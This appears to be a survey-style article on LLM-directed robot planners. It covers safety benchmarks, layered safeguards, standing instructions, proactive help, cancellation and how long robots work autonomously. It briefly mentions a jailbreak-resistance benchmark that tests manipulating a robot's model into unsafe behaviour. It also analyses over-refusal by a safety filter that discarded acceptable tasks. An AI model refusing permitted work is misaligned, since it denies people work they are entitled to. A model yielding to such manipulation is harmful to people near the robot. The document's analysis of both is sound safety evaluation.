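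In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for planners that direct a VLA. According to Hansen and Xu, it tests whether the planner can enforce safety constraints, monitor its surroundings, judge whether a task is physically possible, and ask people for clarification. Parada adds that it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls and requests human intervention when it is uncertain. Neither announcement gives scores for these abilities.

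Two of the four, judging feasibility and asking for help, also bear on persistence, because a planner that can do both could give up an impossible task. Pigey had no tool for doing this. But a planner can also refuse too readily. AutoRT's filter, for example, discarded 28 acceptable tasks. A useful score would therefore have to count needless refusals and questions as well as dangerous actions.

Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner released at the same time, did better than its predecessor at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In tests it stopped a humanoid when someone came close and resumed work by itself once the area was clear. This is a small advance on Inner Monologue and Hi Robot, which needed a person to tell the robot to return to its earlier task. The model card from Google DeepMind (2026) separates these physical abilities from compliance with the company's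 ordinary content policies, and a model that is good at refusing to write harmful text can still overlook a hand in a doorway. On the content policies, ER 2 performed about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model.

Parada lists safety among the improvements in Gemini Robotics 2.5, the VLA that followed in November. On the same day, the company released another benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests whether people can manipulate a robot's model into unsafe behaviour. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports 99.5% resistance, but for the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon, not the new VLA. The figure is also barely relevant to everyday mistakes such as the one about the banana.

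### Are rules in a prompt only advice?

A constitution reaches the model as text, and nothing forces the model to follow it. Ahn and colleagues accept this. They write that prompting a language model does not guarantee obedience, and that a small share of unsafe tasks will pass the filter. Their answer was to surround the model with safeguards that work whether or not it follows the rules:

- Every robot stopped moving if the force on its joints passed a set limit.
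- A person kept all the robots in view unless a barrier enclosed their workspace.
- Anyone could shut a robot down with a physical button.
- Staff removed dangerous objects from the area beforehand.
- Whenever a person was going to steer the robot, that person checked the task first.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but an accident happens only if the holes line up.

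This reply works for sudden contact, because a joint that stops at a force limit will stop regardless of the planner's inputs or outputs. But most of the dangers that the ASIMOV questions cover involve very little force. A robot can cause harm by gently putting peanuts on a plate or a soft toy on a stove. The remaining safeguards against such harms are the model's judgement and the people watching.

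The cheese comparison also assumes that the checks' failures are unrelated. If one check misses a third of bad tasks and a second, unrelated check also misses a third, one in nine bad tasks gets through both. The five bad tasks left in AutoRT's hardest test suggest that two language models with the same constitution are not unrelated checks. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain", a protected module that would examine every command the planner sends to the body, but they did not build it as a complete system. Attackers or a faulty planner would find it harder to interfere with this module, but it would still rely on a model's reading of the rules.

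Stopping near people, as ER 2 does, falls somewhere between the two kinds of safeguard. The robot physically stops, but this depends on a model detecting the person, whereas a force limit or a barrier doesn't depend on the model in that way. An earlier version of *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* described this kind of stop as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

In AutoRT, people were probably the most effective safeguard. They refused the 14 bad tasks that the filter had missed, and they had already removed most of the knives, which left a rule about knives little to prevent. Google DeepMind describes the seven months as safe, and there is no reason to doubt it, but that record is evidence for the whole arrangement and little evidence of how the constitution would have done alone. The arrangement also needed one person for every three to five robots, so the fleet could choose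 its own tasks only while someone was watching.

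## How does a standing instruction differ from a task that ends?

AutoRT's robots worked for seven months on tasks that each lasted a single attempt, because a program kept starting new tasks. The same arrangement can carry out an instruction that has no end date.

"Clear the counter" is a terminating task, which ends when a condition is met. Once the last cup is in the dishwasher, the harness can discard the request. "Keep the counter clear" is a standing instruction, which stays in force until it expires or somebody withdraws it. If the counter is already clear when the instruction arrives, the robot should do nothing and look again later.

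### A rule that starts short tasks

An engineer can turn the terminating version into the standing one by adding a stored rule and a program that watches for the moment to apply it. For the counter, the rule might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Something that doesn't belong on the counter has been there for ten minutes |
| Task to start | "Clear the counter" |
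| Exceptions | Leave the fruit bowl, and wait if anyone is cooking |
| Priority | Below any direct request, above vacuuming |
| Who may change or cancel it | Either parent |
| Expiry | None |

The software then repeats a cycle:

1. The harness waits, with the rule in storage and no task in the planner's context.
2. A trigger occurs. It can be a time, an event such as a door opening, or a state that a camera observes.
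3. The harness checks the exceptions and priority, then gives the planner an ordinary task, "clear the counter".
4. The outer loop carries out that task in the usual way and verifies the result.
5. The harness records the outcome, discards the task and goes back to waiting.

Marking a task "done" ends that task but leaves the standing instruction in force. A series of tasks that end can therefore carry out a standing instruction, provided that the rule, its priority, its exceptions and the list of people who may cancel it persist between tasks. The planner can then start each round with an empty context, and the owner could even replace the model overnight. The harness should also record failures, or a robot that can't lift a heavy pan will try again every ten minutes.

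Simple standing instructions already exist in home robots. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) describes a robot that ignores speech while it is idle but still announces bedtime or reading time from the family's schedule. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), families planning reminders based the triggers on time, place, people and the state of the home. They also wanted to set how long a condition must hold before the robot acts, how often it repeats a reminder and when it stops. If a robot is told to keep a counter clear, a similar delay would stop it from taking away a cup that someone put down to answer the phone.

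Google's *Robotics with streaming*, a guide for developers who use Gemini Robotics ER 2, contains most of the loop that a standing instruction needs. ER 2 needs a text or audio prompt, not just a video frame, to start reasoning, so the sample code sends a "heartbeat" once a second, consisting of the latest frame and a fixed text. If a task is under way, the text tells the model to check the current step and start the next one when that step is complete. If the goal is achieved, the model resets and informs the user. If there is no task, it waits for the user.

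That loop is for tasks that end. A developer could make it serve a standing instruction by changing the last case so that a model with no task checks the counter. The model's weights would stay the same, and the robot would keep returning to the counter because of a few lines of ordinary code. Checking once a second would mean 86,400 checks a day, far more than a counter needs, while checking every ten minutes would mean 144.

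### From picking up a cup to running breakfast

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* ranks delegated work by how much responsibility a robot can reliably carry alone:

| Level | What the robot is responsible for | Breakfast example |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | One local skill and a check of its result | Pick up a cup |
| Task | A complete job that combines several skills | Make and serve coffee |
| Workflow | Several tasks that depend on one another | Prepare breakfast for four |
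| Role | An agreed responsibility that continues across tasks and workflows | Manage breakfast every day around the household's schedules and preferences |

Each level includes those below it. A workflow adds timing and shared resources, since four breakfasts may need the same pan. A role is the only level without a finishing condition. It continues after each breakfast is over, until it expires or somebody withdraws it.

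A robot needs a standing instruction to have a role, but the instruction alone isn't enough. The robot vacuum that starts at nine each morning has a standing instruction, but its owner is still responsible for the floors. The counter rule specifies both its trigger and its task. A robot responsible for breakfast would have to work out many of its tasks for itself, such as asking for milk before it runs out, starting earlier on school days and cooking nothing while the family is away.

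According to the paper, robots can complete tasks in unstructured places such as homes, but they have only begun to manage workflows and have not reached roles. The ladder doesn't specify where the purpose must be stored, so a robot could hold a role by this definition even if the responsibility were stored in a file that its owner wrote.

### Who holds the objective in a warehouse?

Warehouse automation commonly separates the lasting objective from the machines that serve it. Central software holds the orders, stock records and delivery deadlines. It sends a mobile robot a job such as "take this bin from rack 14 to packing station 3". The job ends when the bin arrives. The robot then reports that it is free, and the software sends it another job or directs it to a charger. If the robot breaks down, the software gives the job to a different one, because the orders still have to go out by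 the same deadline.

A simple way to assign the jobs is to minimise total travel time:

minimise Σ_i Σ_j c_ij · x_ij

Here c_ij is the time robot i needs to reach job j, and x_ij is 1 if robot i gets that job and 0 otherwise. With as many robots as jobs, each robot takes one job and each job goes to one robot. Suppose robot A is 20 seconds from job 1 and 30 from job 2, while robot B is 25 seconds from job 1 and 90 from job 2. Sending A to its nearest job leaves job 2 for B, for a total travel time of 110 seconds. Sending A to job 2 and B to job 1 reduces the total to 55 seconds.

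Robot A therefore drives past the nearer job for a reason that isn't in its own instructions. The dispatch software chose job 2 to serve the company's objective, though someone who watched only robot A might conclude that the robot preferred that job. A household robot with a rule file has much the same structure, but it is easier to attribute the goal to the robot when the file, planner and arm are all in one body.

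### Preferences that wait for a request

Some lasting rules never start a task. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), which concerns software agents, defines a standing rule as a long-term preference that determines how the agent should act on a recurring decision. For example, "I'm vegetarian" affects every meal a robot serves but doesn't prompt the robot to prepare one.

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that stores these preferences and uses them to direct a frozen VLA. Each user has a profile of preferences, habits and pictures of their belongings, which the harness adds to the planner's context with every request. When a vegetarian user asks only "Serve me food", the planner combines the profile with its record of the scene and has the robot look for a carrot under a pink cover. If there is meat under the cover, the planner has to change its plan.

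To keep such a profile, the system has to separate lasting preferences from passing ones. "No onions today" should lapse at midnight, while "I don't eat onions" should stay. CarryOn's planner has instructions to save lasting preferences and leave temporary requests in the current conversation. After each plan ends, a background summarizer rereads the dialogue and adds any lasting preferences the planner did not save. The system replaces an entry if the user revises the preference and removes it if the user retracts the preference.

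CarryOn protects its records of the scene more strictly than its records of user preferences. If the robot finds that a remembered location is empty, a validator sends back any new plan that fails to correct the record. Preferences are protected by the planner's instructions and the summarizer, which both depend on a model's reading of what the user meant, so a preference meant for "today" could become a permanent rule if the model misreads it.

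The project's main figures measure safety and recovery, not how often the robot files an instruction correctly. A filter that blocks movements likely to cause a collision cut the share of runs with safety violations from 52.6% to 6.1%, and refined recovery skills raised successful recoveries from 13% to 80%. Wang and colleagues also report that the robot chose subtasks that matched different users' preferences.

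### Learning when to help

A robot can also learn its triggers by watching someone. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, tried this with a morning routine at a desk, in which the user eats cereal, works on a laptop and wipes their mouth. The memory is a text file with three kinds of entry:

- **States** are phases of the routine, such as preparing the meal or eating it.
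- **Trigger-action pairs** belong to a state. For example, when the user sits down with an empty bowl, the robot should bring the cereal.
- **Transitions** are events that mark the start of a new phase, such as picking up the spoon.

The states are there because the same scene can require opposite actions. An empty bowl on the desk may mean that the user wants cereal or has finished eating.

Once a second, a vision-language model reads this file and five recent video frames, then names a task, or outputs "NO_ACT" if no help is needed. π0.5, given extra training on ten demonstrations of each task, carries out the tasks. At the end of the day, the vision-language model spends about a minute reviewing the day's video and any feedback. If it finds that the user fetched the cereal after bringing out a bowl, it can add a rule to bring the cereal next time.

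Lee and colleagues scored the predictions on recorded video over five days, for six tasks ranging from bringing milk to throwing away a used wipe. The average delay before the system first proposed the right help fell from about five seconds on the first day to about one second on the fifth. Systems without memory mostly proposed nothing. A plain list of triggers helped at first but soon stopped improving, which suggests that both the states and the rules were useful. The version with states was more likely to act when the user needed no help.

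NO_ACT gives this robot a way to wait, which the networks that moved after an empty instruction did not have. The researchers wrote its standing instruction, "Proactively help the user before they ask," and kept it the same throughout. The robot learned when the user wants cereal, but the instruction to help was in its prompt from the start.

### Appliances that report their own state

Triggers can come from appliances as well as cameras. A modern washing machine, for example, can report that its cycle has ended. *PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated smart home with 84 device models that a robot can operate by hand or through software. The simulator follows Matter, an industry standard for connected appliances. When the robot presses a button, it also changes the state that the software reports.

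They also asked people what they would want a robot to do in such a home. Of 1,443 usable requests from 108 people, software commands alone could complete only 39.6%, because the rest also needed the robot to handle something or look at it. Of all the requests, 58.4% involved checking a device or waiting for an event, so waiting is an ordinary part of household work, even in tasks that end. PAIR's planner decides what to do every five seconds of simulated time, and its options include waiting, issuing a new subtask and ending the episode.

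None of the systems tested completed any of the 120 evaluation episodes. Access to the devices' software raised the success rate for operating them from 0.4% to about 14%, with either π0.5 or a version of GR00T as the motor policy. But most runs had already failed at driving, grasping or opening a door. Even when the simulator carried out every physical step perfectly, the best planner completed an average of only 57.3% of its plan.

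These were single tasks with set goals, so PAIR doesn't test whether a robot can keep following a rule for weeks. It does show that good triggers solve only part of the problem. A washing machine can signal exactly when to start unloading, even if the robot can't yet do the unloading. Under a standing rule, a failed attempt also leaves the trigger in place, because the wet clothes are still in the machine.

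### When is unrequested help welcome?

A rule that the robot inferred for itself carries another risk, because nobody asked for the help. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of assistance by what the robot knows. A reactive robot knows the person's goal and how the person will pursue it. A collaborative robot knows the goal but has to work out how the person will pursue it. An unprompted robot knows neither, and must use the present scene and past behaviour to infer what the person wants.

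They measure the robot's usefulness against what would have happened without it:

benefit = ΔV − ΔC

ΔV is the change in the value of what gets done, and ΔC is the change in the effort and other burdens of doing it. If the robot puts a cereal bowl on the table just before the user would have, ΔC is negative and everyone is better off. If it puts the bowl away in an unexpected cupboard, ΔC is positive because the user has to look for it.

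Earlier studies of this kind of help replayed recordings of people's days and scored how well a robot predicted their next moves. Someone in a recording can't react to a misplaced bowl. Patel and Chernova instead simulated three households in which a language model decided how the user responded to each unexpected action. The user could accept it, undo it or move the object to where it was needed. The percentages below are shares of the actions that the user would have taken alone:

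| Method | Actions saved, minus those spent undoing | Actions the robot made harder |
|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO, an earlier method | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK, an earlier method | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| Language model with a simple prompt | −174.5% | 62.1% |
| GAP, their own method | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| A robot that knows the user's future moves | 44.4% | 8.2% |

STREAK created about 160 extra actions for every 100 that the user would have taken alone. It had scored 0.677 on the recordings, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and unwanted help, but it scored only 0.002 with a user who reacted. Its mistakes changed the state of the home, which led to more mistakes, and retraining on the results did not stop this.

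GAP groups past actions into goals, such as a cereal breakfast, and predicts which goal comes next. It acts only when its confidence is high enough and the time is right. It also learns which placements the user tends to accept, and if the user has just undone one, it leaves that object alone for a while. A user can therefore temporarily withdraw permission to move a bowl by putting it back, without saying anything to the robot.

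Even so, GAP made about one in nine of the user's actions harder. The simulation gave every ordinary action the same weight, but a real person may mind a robot moving their medication far more than one moving a bowl. No real users took part, so the 17.7% result is a reason to test GAP in homes, but it doesn't estimate how much work GAP would save there. The desk study has a similar limitation, because the person in its recorded video couldn't react to unwanted cereal.

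### Several people, competing rules

A robot in a shared home also has to decide whose instructions to follow. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models as planners for a simulated household robot in 750 scored episodes across six separate simulated weeks. All the frontier models succeeded least often in the week devoted to situations with several people, and they had particular trouble reconciling competing requests.

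One person's standing instruction can restrict what the robot does for another. In one episode, Theo asks the robot to keep a wedding slideshow secret from Aria, his fiancée. When Aria asks about it, the robot fails if it reveals the slideshow, hints at it or lies. The models were generally good at remembering earlier conversations but worse at working out what each resident knew or believed. Before each episode, the benchmark supplied a correct history of the week's dialogue, so the scores don't measure whether a robot could keep its history correct despite its own mistakes.

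Separate profiles don't settle these conflicts, because CarryOn's planner applies the profile of whoever makes the request. If a meat-eater orders dinner for two, the planner won't apply the partner's vegetarian rule, which is in a different profile.

Rules can also conflict when nobody is there. Suppose one resident wants the counter clear and another wants the fruit bowl kept on it. Following either rule triggers the other, so the robot could carry the bowl back and forth until its battery runs out. Checking each task separately would not reveal the problem, because every task would succeed. The harness needs to rank the rules, or at least detect objects that keep moving between the same two places.

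### Rules that outlive their reasons

A stored rule can outlast the habit it was based on. Lee and colleagues tested this by changing the user's routine from eating cereal to taking vitamins. The memory recovered after one update, but updates happen only at the end of the day, so a robot would follow the old rules for the first day of a new routine.

Fast revision also has a drawback if the change is temporary. In Wang and Srivastava's simulated homes, written notes that dropped a resident's sick-day habits after the resident recovered did not help when the illness returned. A robot's rules could lose a family's holiday routine in the same way.

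Storing the reason with the rule would help. "Keep the stair gate closed while the baby is visiting" includes what Levesque and colleagues call q, the condition that justifies the commitment. The software can then check whether the baby has left, instead of inferring from people's behaviour that the rule no longer matters. If the record contains only "keep the stair gate closed", someone has to remember to cancel the rule.

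### Withdrawing an instruction

If someone says "stop" while a robot is clearing the counter, they may want it to put down the glass, leave the counter alone tonight or never clear it again. If the harness cancels only the current task, the standing rule starts it again ten minutes later because the counter is still cluttered. If the harness deletes only the rule, the arm carries on with the glass. To withdraw the instruction fully, the harness has to delete the rule and any queued copies, and cancel the task in progress.

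The two kinds of stop also need different permissions. Anyone in the room should be able to halt the arm, as with AutoRT's shutdown button, but fewer people should be able to delete a rule. In one LUDIUS episode, a young child asks for a cup of wine, mistaking it for juice, and the robot has to move the cup out of reach. If children could delete household rules, they could delete the one about wine.

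*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* distinguishes between the planner requesting a cancellation, the skill accepting it and the cancellation being complete. Suppose the robot is reaching for a red cup when the user says, "Not the red cup, the blue one." A monitor running alongside the planner detects the remark and interrupts the planner, which sends a stop request to the grasping skill. The arm may still be moving when the skill replies, so the harness has to confirm that the first movement has ended and that the body is in a suitable position before sending the arm towards the blue cup.

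ER 2 handles the reasoning side of such an interruption. If a new prompt arrives while the model is generating a response, it abandons that reasoning and cancels pending tool calls. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API reference*, which covers the general interface behind ER 2's streaming version, lists a message that the server sends when a user's interruption cancels a function call.

The message goes to the developer's program, which has to stop the robot. In Google's sample code, the function that carries out a movement is a placeholder for the developer to replace. If the replacement doesn't pass the cancellation on to the controller, the gripper may still be closing on the red cup after the planner has removed the cup from its plan.

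A robot that stops correctly may be left holding a full glass over the floor. The harness then has to permit one more short task, putting the glass down safely, even though the instruction that led to it no longer applies.

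## How long do robots now work without human help?

A robot given a standing instruction such as "keep the counter clear" must still be working a week later. Companies now report humanoids that sort parcels for 200 hours or complete a full factory shift, but the reports use different measures, and few include how often a person stepped in.

### Two hundred hours of three-second tasks

In May 2026 Figure, the company behind Helix, began livestreaming three humanoids sorting parcels. In *Amerykanie pokazali coś, co mnie niepokoi*, Kowal (2026) describes how a robot picks up a small parcel, finds the barcode, turns the parcel and places it on a conveyor belt the right way round. Figure had planned to stop after eight hours but kept going. After 24 hours the robots had sorted more than 28,000 parcels, or about one every three seconds. Live in the Future reports that the test lasted 200 hours.

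There are four ways to measure this run, and they give very different answers:

| Measure | Figure's parcel run |
|---|---|
| Hours powered on | 200 for the sorting station, three or four at a stretch for each robot |
| Length of one task | About three seconds |
| Tasks in a row without a reset | Tens of thousands, if a reset means that a person restores the scene or restarts the software |
| Time without human help | All of it, by Figure's account |

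The robots took turns because each could work only a few hours before it had to recharge, according to AI Directory. Figure says nobody steered them remotely, which leaves open whether anyone cleared a jam or tidied the pile of parcels.

Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, reported "zero failures" after the first day, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. But Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* quotes Ayanna Howard, an engineering dean at Ohio State University, who noticed parcels with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot had knocked off the belt. Both accounts can be true if a failure means a stoppage, because a parcel facing the wrong way doesn't stop the belt. It would cause trouble later in a working depot, but this run took place at Figure's own headquarters, according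 to goargulaainews.web.app (2026).

Completing a long task is different from running for a long time. A parcel sorter doesn't need to keep track of a parcel once it is on the belt, but a robot loading a dishwasher has to get through dozens of steps that depend on one another. In January, Figure showed a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes, a task that Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, breaks down into 61 separate actions. If every action has to work the first time, each must succeed 99.8% of the time for the whole task to succeed 90% of the time.

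### How much does a run without a stop prove?

Suppose a robot needs help at random moments, on average λ times an hour. The chance that it gets through T hours without help is

P(no help in T hours) = e^(−λT)

The chance that a robot runs for T hours without help falls to 5% when λ, the average number of times it needs help per hour, is 3/T. A run of T hours without help is therefore good evidence only that the robot needs help less often than once every T/3 hours. If Figure's 200 hours passed without a stoppage, the true average could still be one every 67 hours. To show with the same confidence that a robot needs help less than once a month, it would have to run for three months without help.

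The formula assumes that the last hour is no riskier than the first. This overestimates robots' reliability, because their motors heat up and their parts wear.

### Factories and warehouses

Before the parcel run, Figure's earlier model, F.02, spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Live in the Future reports that the robots moved over 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours. That works out to about one part every 50 seconds of work, but only about 26 hours of work a week. We can't tell from the total how long the robots worked without a break, and if several robots shared those hours, each worked less than 26 hours a week on average.

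In November 2026, two humanoids sorted parts for a full eight-hour shift at an electric-car factory run by the Chinese company Xiaomi. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift* (Maxam, 2026) reports that the robots' success rate had risen from 90.2% in March to 98% by July. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) says the company reported no malfunctions during the shift but wouldn't disclose how many parts the robots sorted, so Neely calls it a test of endurance, not productivity.

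It isn't a very demanding test of endurance either. Two robots working eight hours each total 16 robot-hours, which by the formula above is compatible with a malfunction every five or six robot-hours. The success rate is separate from the malfunction rate. If 98% applied to single parts, and a robot handled one a minute, it would get about ten wrong in an eight-hour shift without ever malfunctioning.

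The Mercedes-Benz trial of Gemini Robotics 2.5 has a published success rate of 96% but no published duration. Dyna Robotics, which sells robots to businesses, has reported a success rate for one model and a duration for the next. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, the company's Dyna-2 model met customers' acceptance criteria 87% of the time at sites that had contributed no training data. Its successor, Dyna-2.1, completed an hour-long workflow in a laundry room. This is a single company's demonstration, but an hour of interdependent jobs is better evidence that a robot can keep track of a goal than 200 hours of handling parcels.

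The largest totals come from a machine with a much narrower job, Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads boxes from trailers and shipping containers. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) puts the worldwide fleet's current pace at about 800,000 boxes a week. At that pace, unloading 50 million would take more than a year. Robots like this are clearly doing steady commercial work, but the box count doesn't show how often workers had to free a stuck box, and the warehouse, not the robot, keeps track of which trailer comes next.

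The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 Apollo humanoid robots in its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

### Thirty strange homes

Homes are harder because nobody has arranged them for a robot. In September 2026, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its model Helix 2.5. Adcock (2026) posted four hours of video of the robot working there. Figure had collected no data in these homes beforehand, though it had trained the robot on the same three chores elsewhere.

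Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, sets out the rules and the counts:

| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | No pretraining | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | One minute per toy | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | Three minutes per towel | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 (62%) |
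| Making the bed | Both pillows and both upper corners of the duvet in place, duvet spread flat | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Both versions had the same training on the chores, but only Helix 2.5 had first learned from Index, Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. Figure gives the lower total as 9%, and Salvador (2026) repeats that number in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, but the counts come to 8.3%.

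The trials gave no partial credit, and a trial ended as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety. The 56% is therefore the rate of success without help, which makes it more informative than most of the factory figures.

The robot may well be better at picking up a toy than at folding a towel, even though tidying toys looks like the hardest chore. Tidying toys also has the most chances to go wrong. If each of the 14 toys were an independent attempt, a 94% success rate per toy would produce the 40% in the table. The same calculation for the four towels gives a success rate of only 89% per towel.

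Each trial was also short. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes one demonstration in which tidying a room took about a minute and a half, and another in which four towels took more than five minutes. People scattered the toys and rumpled the bedding again between trials, so each of the 237 successes counts as only one task completed without a reset. Each chore had its own version of the network, so the test doesn't show that a robot could finish the towels and go on to the bed.

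Another company, Sunday Robotics, reports 99.1% success at folding laundry in unfamiliar homes, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*. It used one version of its network without adapting it to each home. The gap between 99.1% and Figure's 62% for towels may be partly due to different definitions of success. If 99.1% is the rate for one garment, all the garments in a basket of 30 would be folded correctly about 76% of the time.

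### Someone else at the controls

When 1X opened orders for NEO, the best-known household humanoid, in October 2025, it offered owners human help with chores the robot had not learned. The owner books a session, and a 1X employee steers NEO remotely while watching through its cameras.

Letting a remote operator take over is a sensible way to get the dishes done. In AutoRT, people who steered the robots succeeded far more often than either automatic method. But a robot's hours in the home don't measure its autonomy unless the company separates the time it worked alone from the time an operator controlled it. Even in 30 seconds, an operator may do the part the robot can't, such as finding a hidden cup or noticing that the tap is still running. The operator, rather than the planner, is then choosing the next step. The operator can also see into the house, so the owner gives up some privacy.

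A fair report on a home robot should give the number of interventions per hour, how long each lasted, and whether the robot or a person noticed that help was needed. Who noticed matters most when the robot has a standing instruction. A robot that calls for help when it gets stuck can look after a kitchen while its owner is out, but one that relies on its owner to discover problems still needs supervision.

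### Weeks of work before language models

Some robots worked for weeks at a time long before language models were used as planners. STRANDS, a European research project that began in 2013, put wheeled robots in office buildings and in an Austrian care home. The robots navigated with maps, took their tasks from a scheduler and drove to a charging dock when their batteries ran low. Over four deployments, they operated for 104 days and travelled 116 kilometres in total.

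The STRANDS team also had a good definition of when a run was over. A run ended if the robot had a failure it couldn't recover from, or if an expert had to intervene without the robot having asked. The robot could ask someone nearby for simple help without ending the run.

Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots, wheeled robots that escorted visitors and carried things between offices, relied on asking people for help. They had no arms, so a CoBot that needed the lift asked a passer-by to press the button. By late 2014 the robots had covered more than 1,000 kilometres on their own. People booked tasks in advance, and a scheduler decided which robot would do each task and when.

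A robot doesn't need a language model to keep a map for months, resume work after charging or honour a booking made the day before. Instead of a large model, these robots had a narrow set of tasks and bodies that could do little damage. A confused wheeled robot can usually stop where it is, while an arm holding a full glass can't always do that. The wheeled robots' goals came from the schedule and the people who filled it, much as in a warehouse today.

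The same is broadly true of an autonomous materials laboratory that ran for 17 days in 2023. Robot arms moved powders between stations that mixed, heated and X-rayed them, and software used the results to choose what to try next. The laboratory did adjust its own plans, within a search that people had set up. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that other scientists later disputed how new its products were.

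### What ends a run

Companies rarely publish the logs needed to rank the causes of robot stoppages, but the cases show several that stop robots in different ways.

Battery life is the most predictable limit on how long a robot can work without help. A robot that has to charge every three or four hours can't do a job continuously by itself, but three robots can take turns if something arranges the handover. Each robot also has to pass the state of the job to the next, which is easy with parcels and harder with a half-made bed.

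**Heat and wear** are less visible. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes how motors warm up over hours of work and voltage sags under load, so the same command produces a weaker or later movement. Some actuators, the motor units in a robot's joints, switch off after overheating and stay off until someone restarts them. The paper also cites a simulation that changed only details such as the camera's mounting, the calibration and the gripper pads. At the most severe setting, the average success rate of eight VLAs fell from 93.2% to 50.9%. A policy that worked in the morning could therefore do worse on the same task by evening, and a policy without memory would have no record of the decline.

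Hardware also limits how long a robot can work. Figure says in *F.02 Decommission* (2026) that it retired its F.02 robots in September 2026 because maintaining them no longer made sense as its newer fleet grew. The company had robots jump into molten steel at a Finnish foundry. A responsibility meant to last for years has to be stored somewhere that survives the robot.

**Failed grasps** get the most attention in research, but they often don't stop a robot from working without human help. In Figure's tidying demonstration, the robot missed the last object, changed its angle and tried again. A failed grasp becomes serious when the robot repeats it unchanged or drops an object it can't pick up.

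Undetected errors don't end a run, so they don't show up in endurance records. A sorter that never checks its barcodes can run longer than one that stops at every doubtful parcel. A long run without a stop therefore means little unless somebody also inspects the work.

**Unplanned situations** caused the most revealing failures of the autumn. On 2 and 3 November, six G2 humanoids from the Chinese company Agibot worked for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store open to customers. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports 1,730 completed tasks, including 683 greetings and 147 coffees. People tested the robots by putting obstacles in their way and shaking a container while one was picking up food.

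Four of the six robots passed the assessment. The cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin during the night, left its route and ended up outside the store. The robot that patrolled the shelves kept moving but didn't inspect and restock them often enough to keep up with sales. TechSpot notes that the reports don't mention whether any robot needed charging breaks, maintenance or human help.

### Has any robot held a role?

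According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, nobody has yet reported a robot that holds a role in an unstructured setting without human repair. The Shanghai store is the best recent test of that claim, because it was open to the public and the robots had posts to fill, but it doesn't refute the claim. A day is a short time to hold a role, the extent of human help is unclear, and the two robots that failed had the jobs closest to standing responsibilities. Keeping shelves stocked, for example, requires noticing gaps without being told, whereas making a coffee is a single task that begins with an order.

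The STRANDS robots and the CoBots are a stronger challenge because they worked for weeks among people who hadn't changed their routines to suit them, and returned to their duties day after day. But researchers were on call, and the duties were mostly scheduled errands and patrols. Whether the robots held a role depends on how much initiative a role requires. Robot vacuums raise the same question in a simpler form. They work in untidy homes for years, but people empty them, untangle them from cables and decide whether the floor is clean.

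"Without human repair" may also be too strict a condition. A human caretaker sometimes calls an electrician and is still responsible for the building. By that standard, a CoBot that asks someone to press the lift button is doing its job, but a cleaning robot that wanders into the street is not. Neely advises buyers to ask for a log of exceptions that shows how often the machine stops, what it does then, and who notices. Such a log would be enough to test the claim properly under the STRANDS rule, in which only unrequested rescues reset the clock.

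The public record supports the claim, at least for robots that handle objects, but it is weak evidence either way because companies probably publish selectively. A company that knew its robot had worked for a month without human help would probably announce it. If the robot needed help every afternoon, the company would probably report how many boxes it had moved instead.

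## What changes when a robot learns from its own work?

A robot has learned from its work when it does something differently next time. A record of what happened doesn't by itself change how the robot plans or moves, so a robot that fails at the same drawer every afternoon could remember each failure and still fail again the next day.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* distinguishes three kinds of change. In adaptation, a robot adjusts to the task at hand, as π0.6 did when it tried a new grasp height after missing a chopstick. In continual improvement, the system keeps a change and verifies that it helps later work. In recursive self-improvement, the system gets better at finding and testing changes, which makes later improvements easier.

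Developers use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. *EmbodiedSmith* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to software that generates simulated scenes and robot tasks and uses each to correct the other. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* quotes a survey that found no demonstration of recursive self-improvement in physical robots. Continual improvement is better documented. Existing systems achieve it by changing written lessons, stored programs, the harness or the policy's weights.

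### Lessons kept as text

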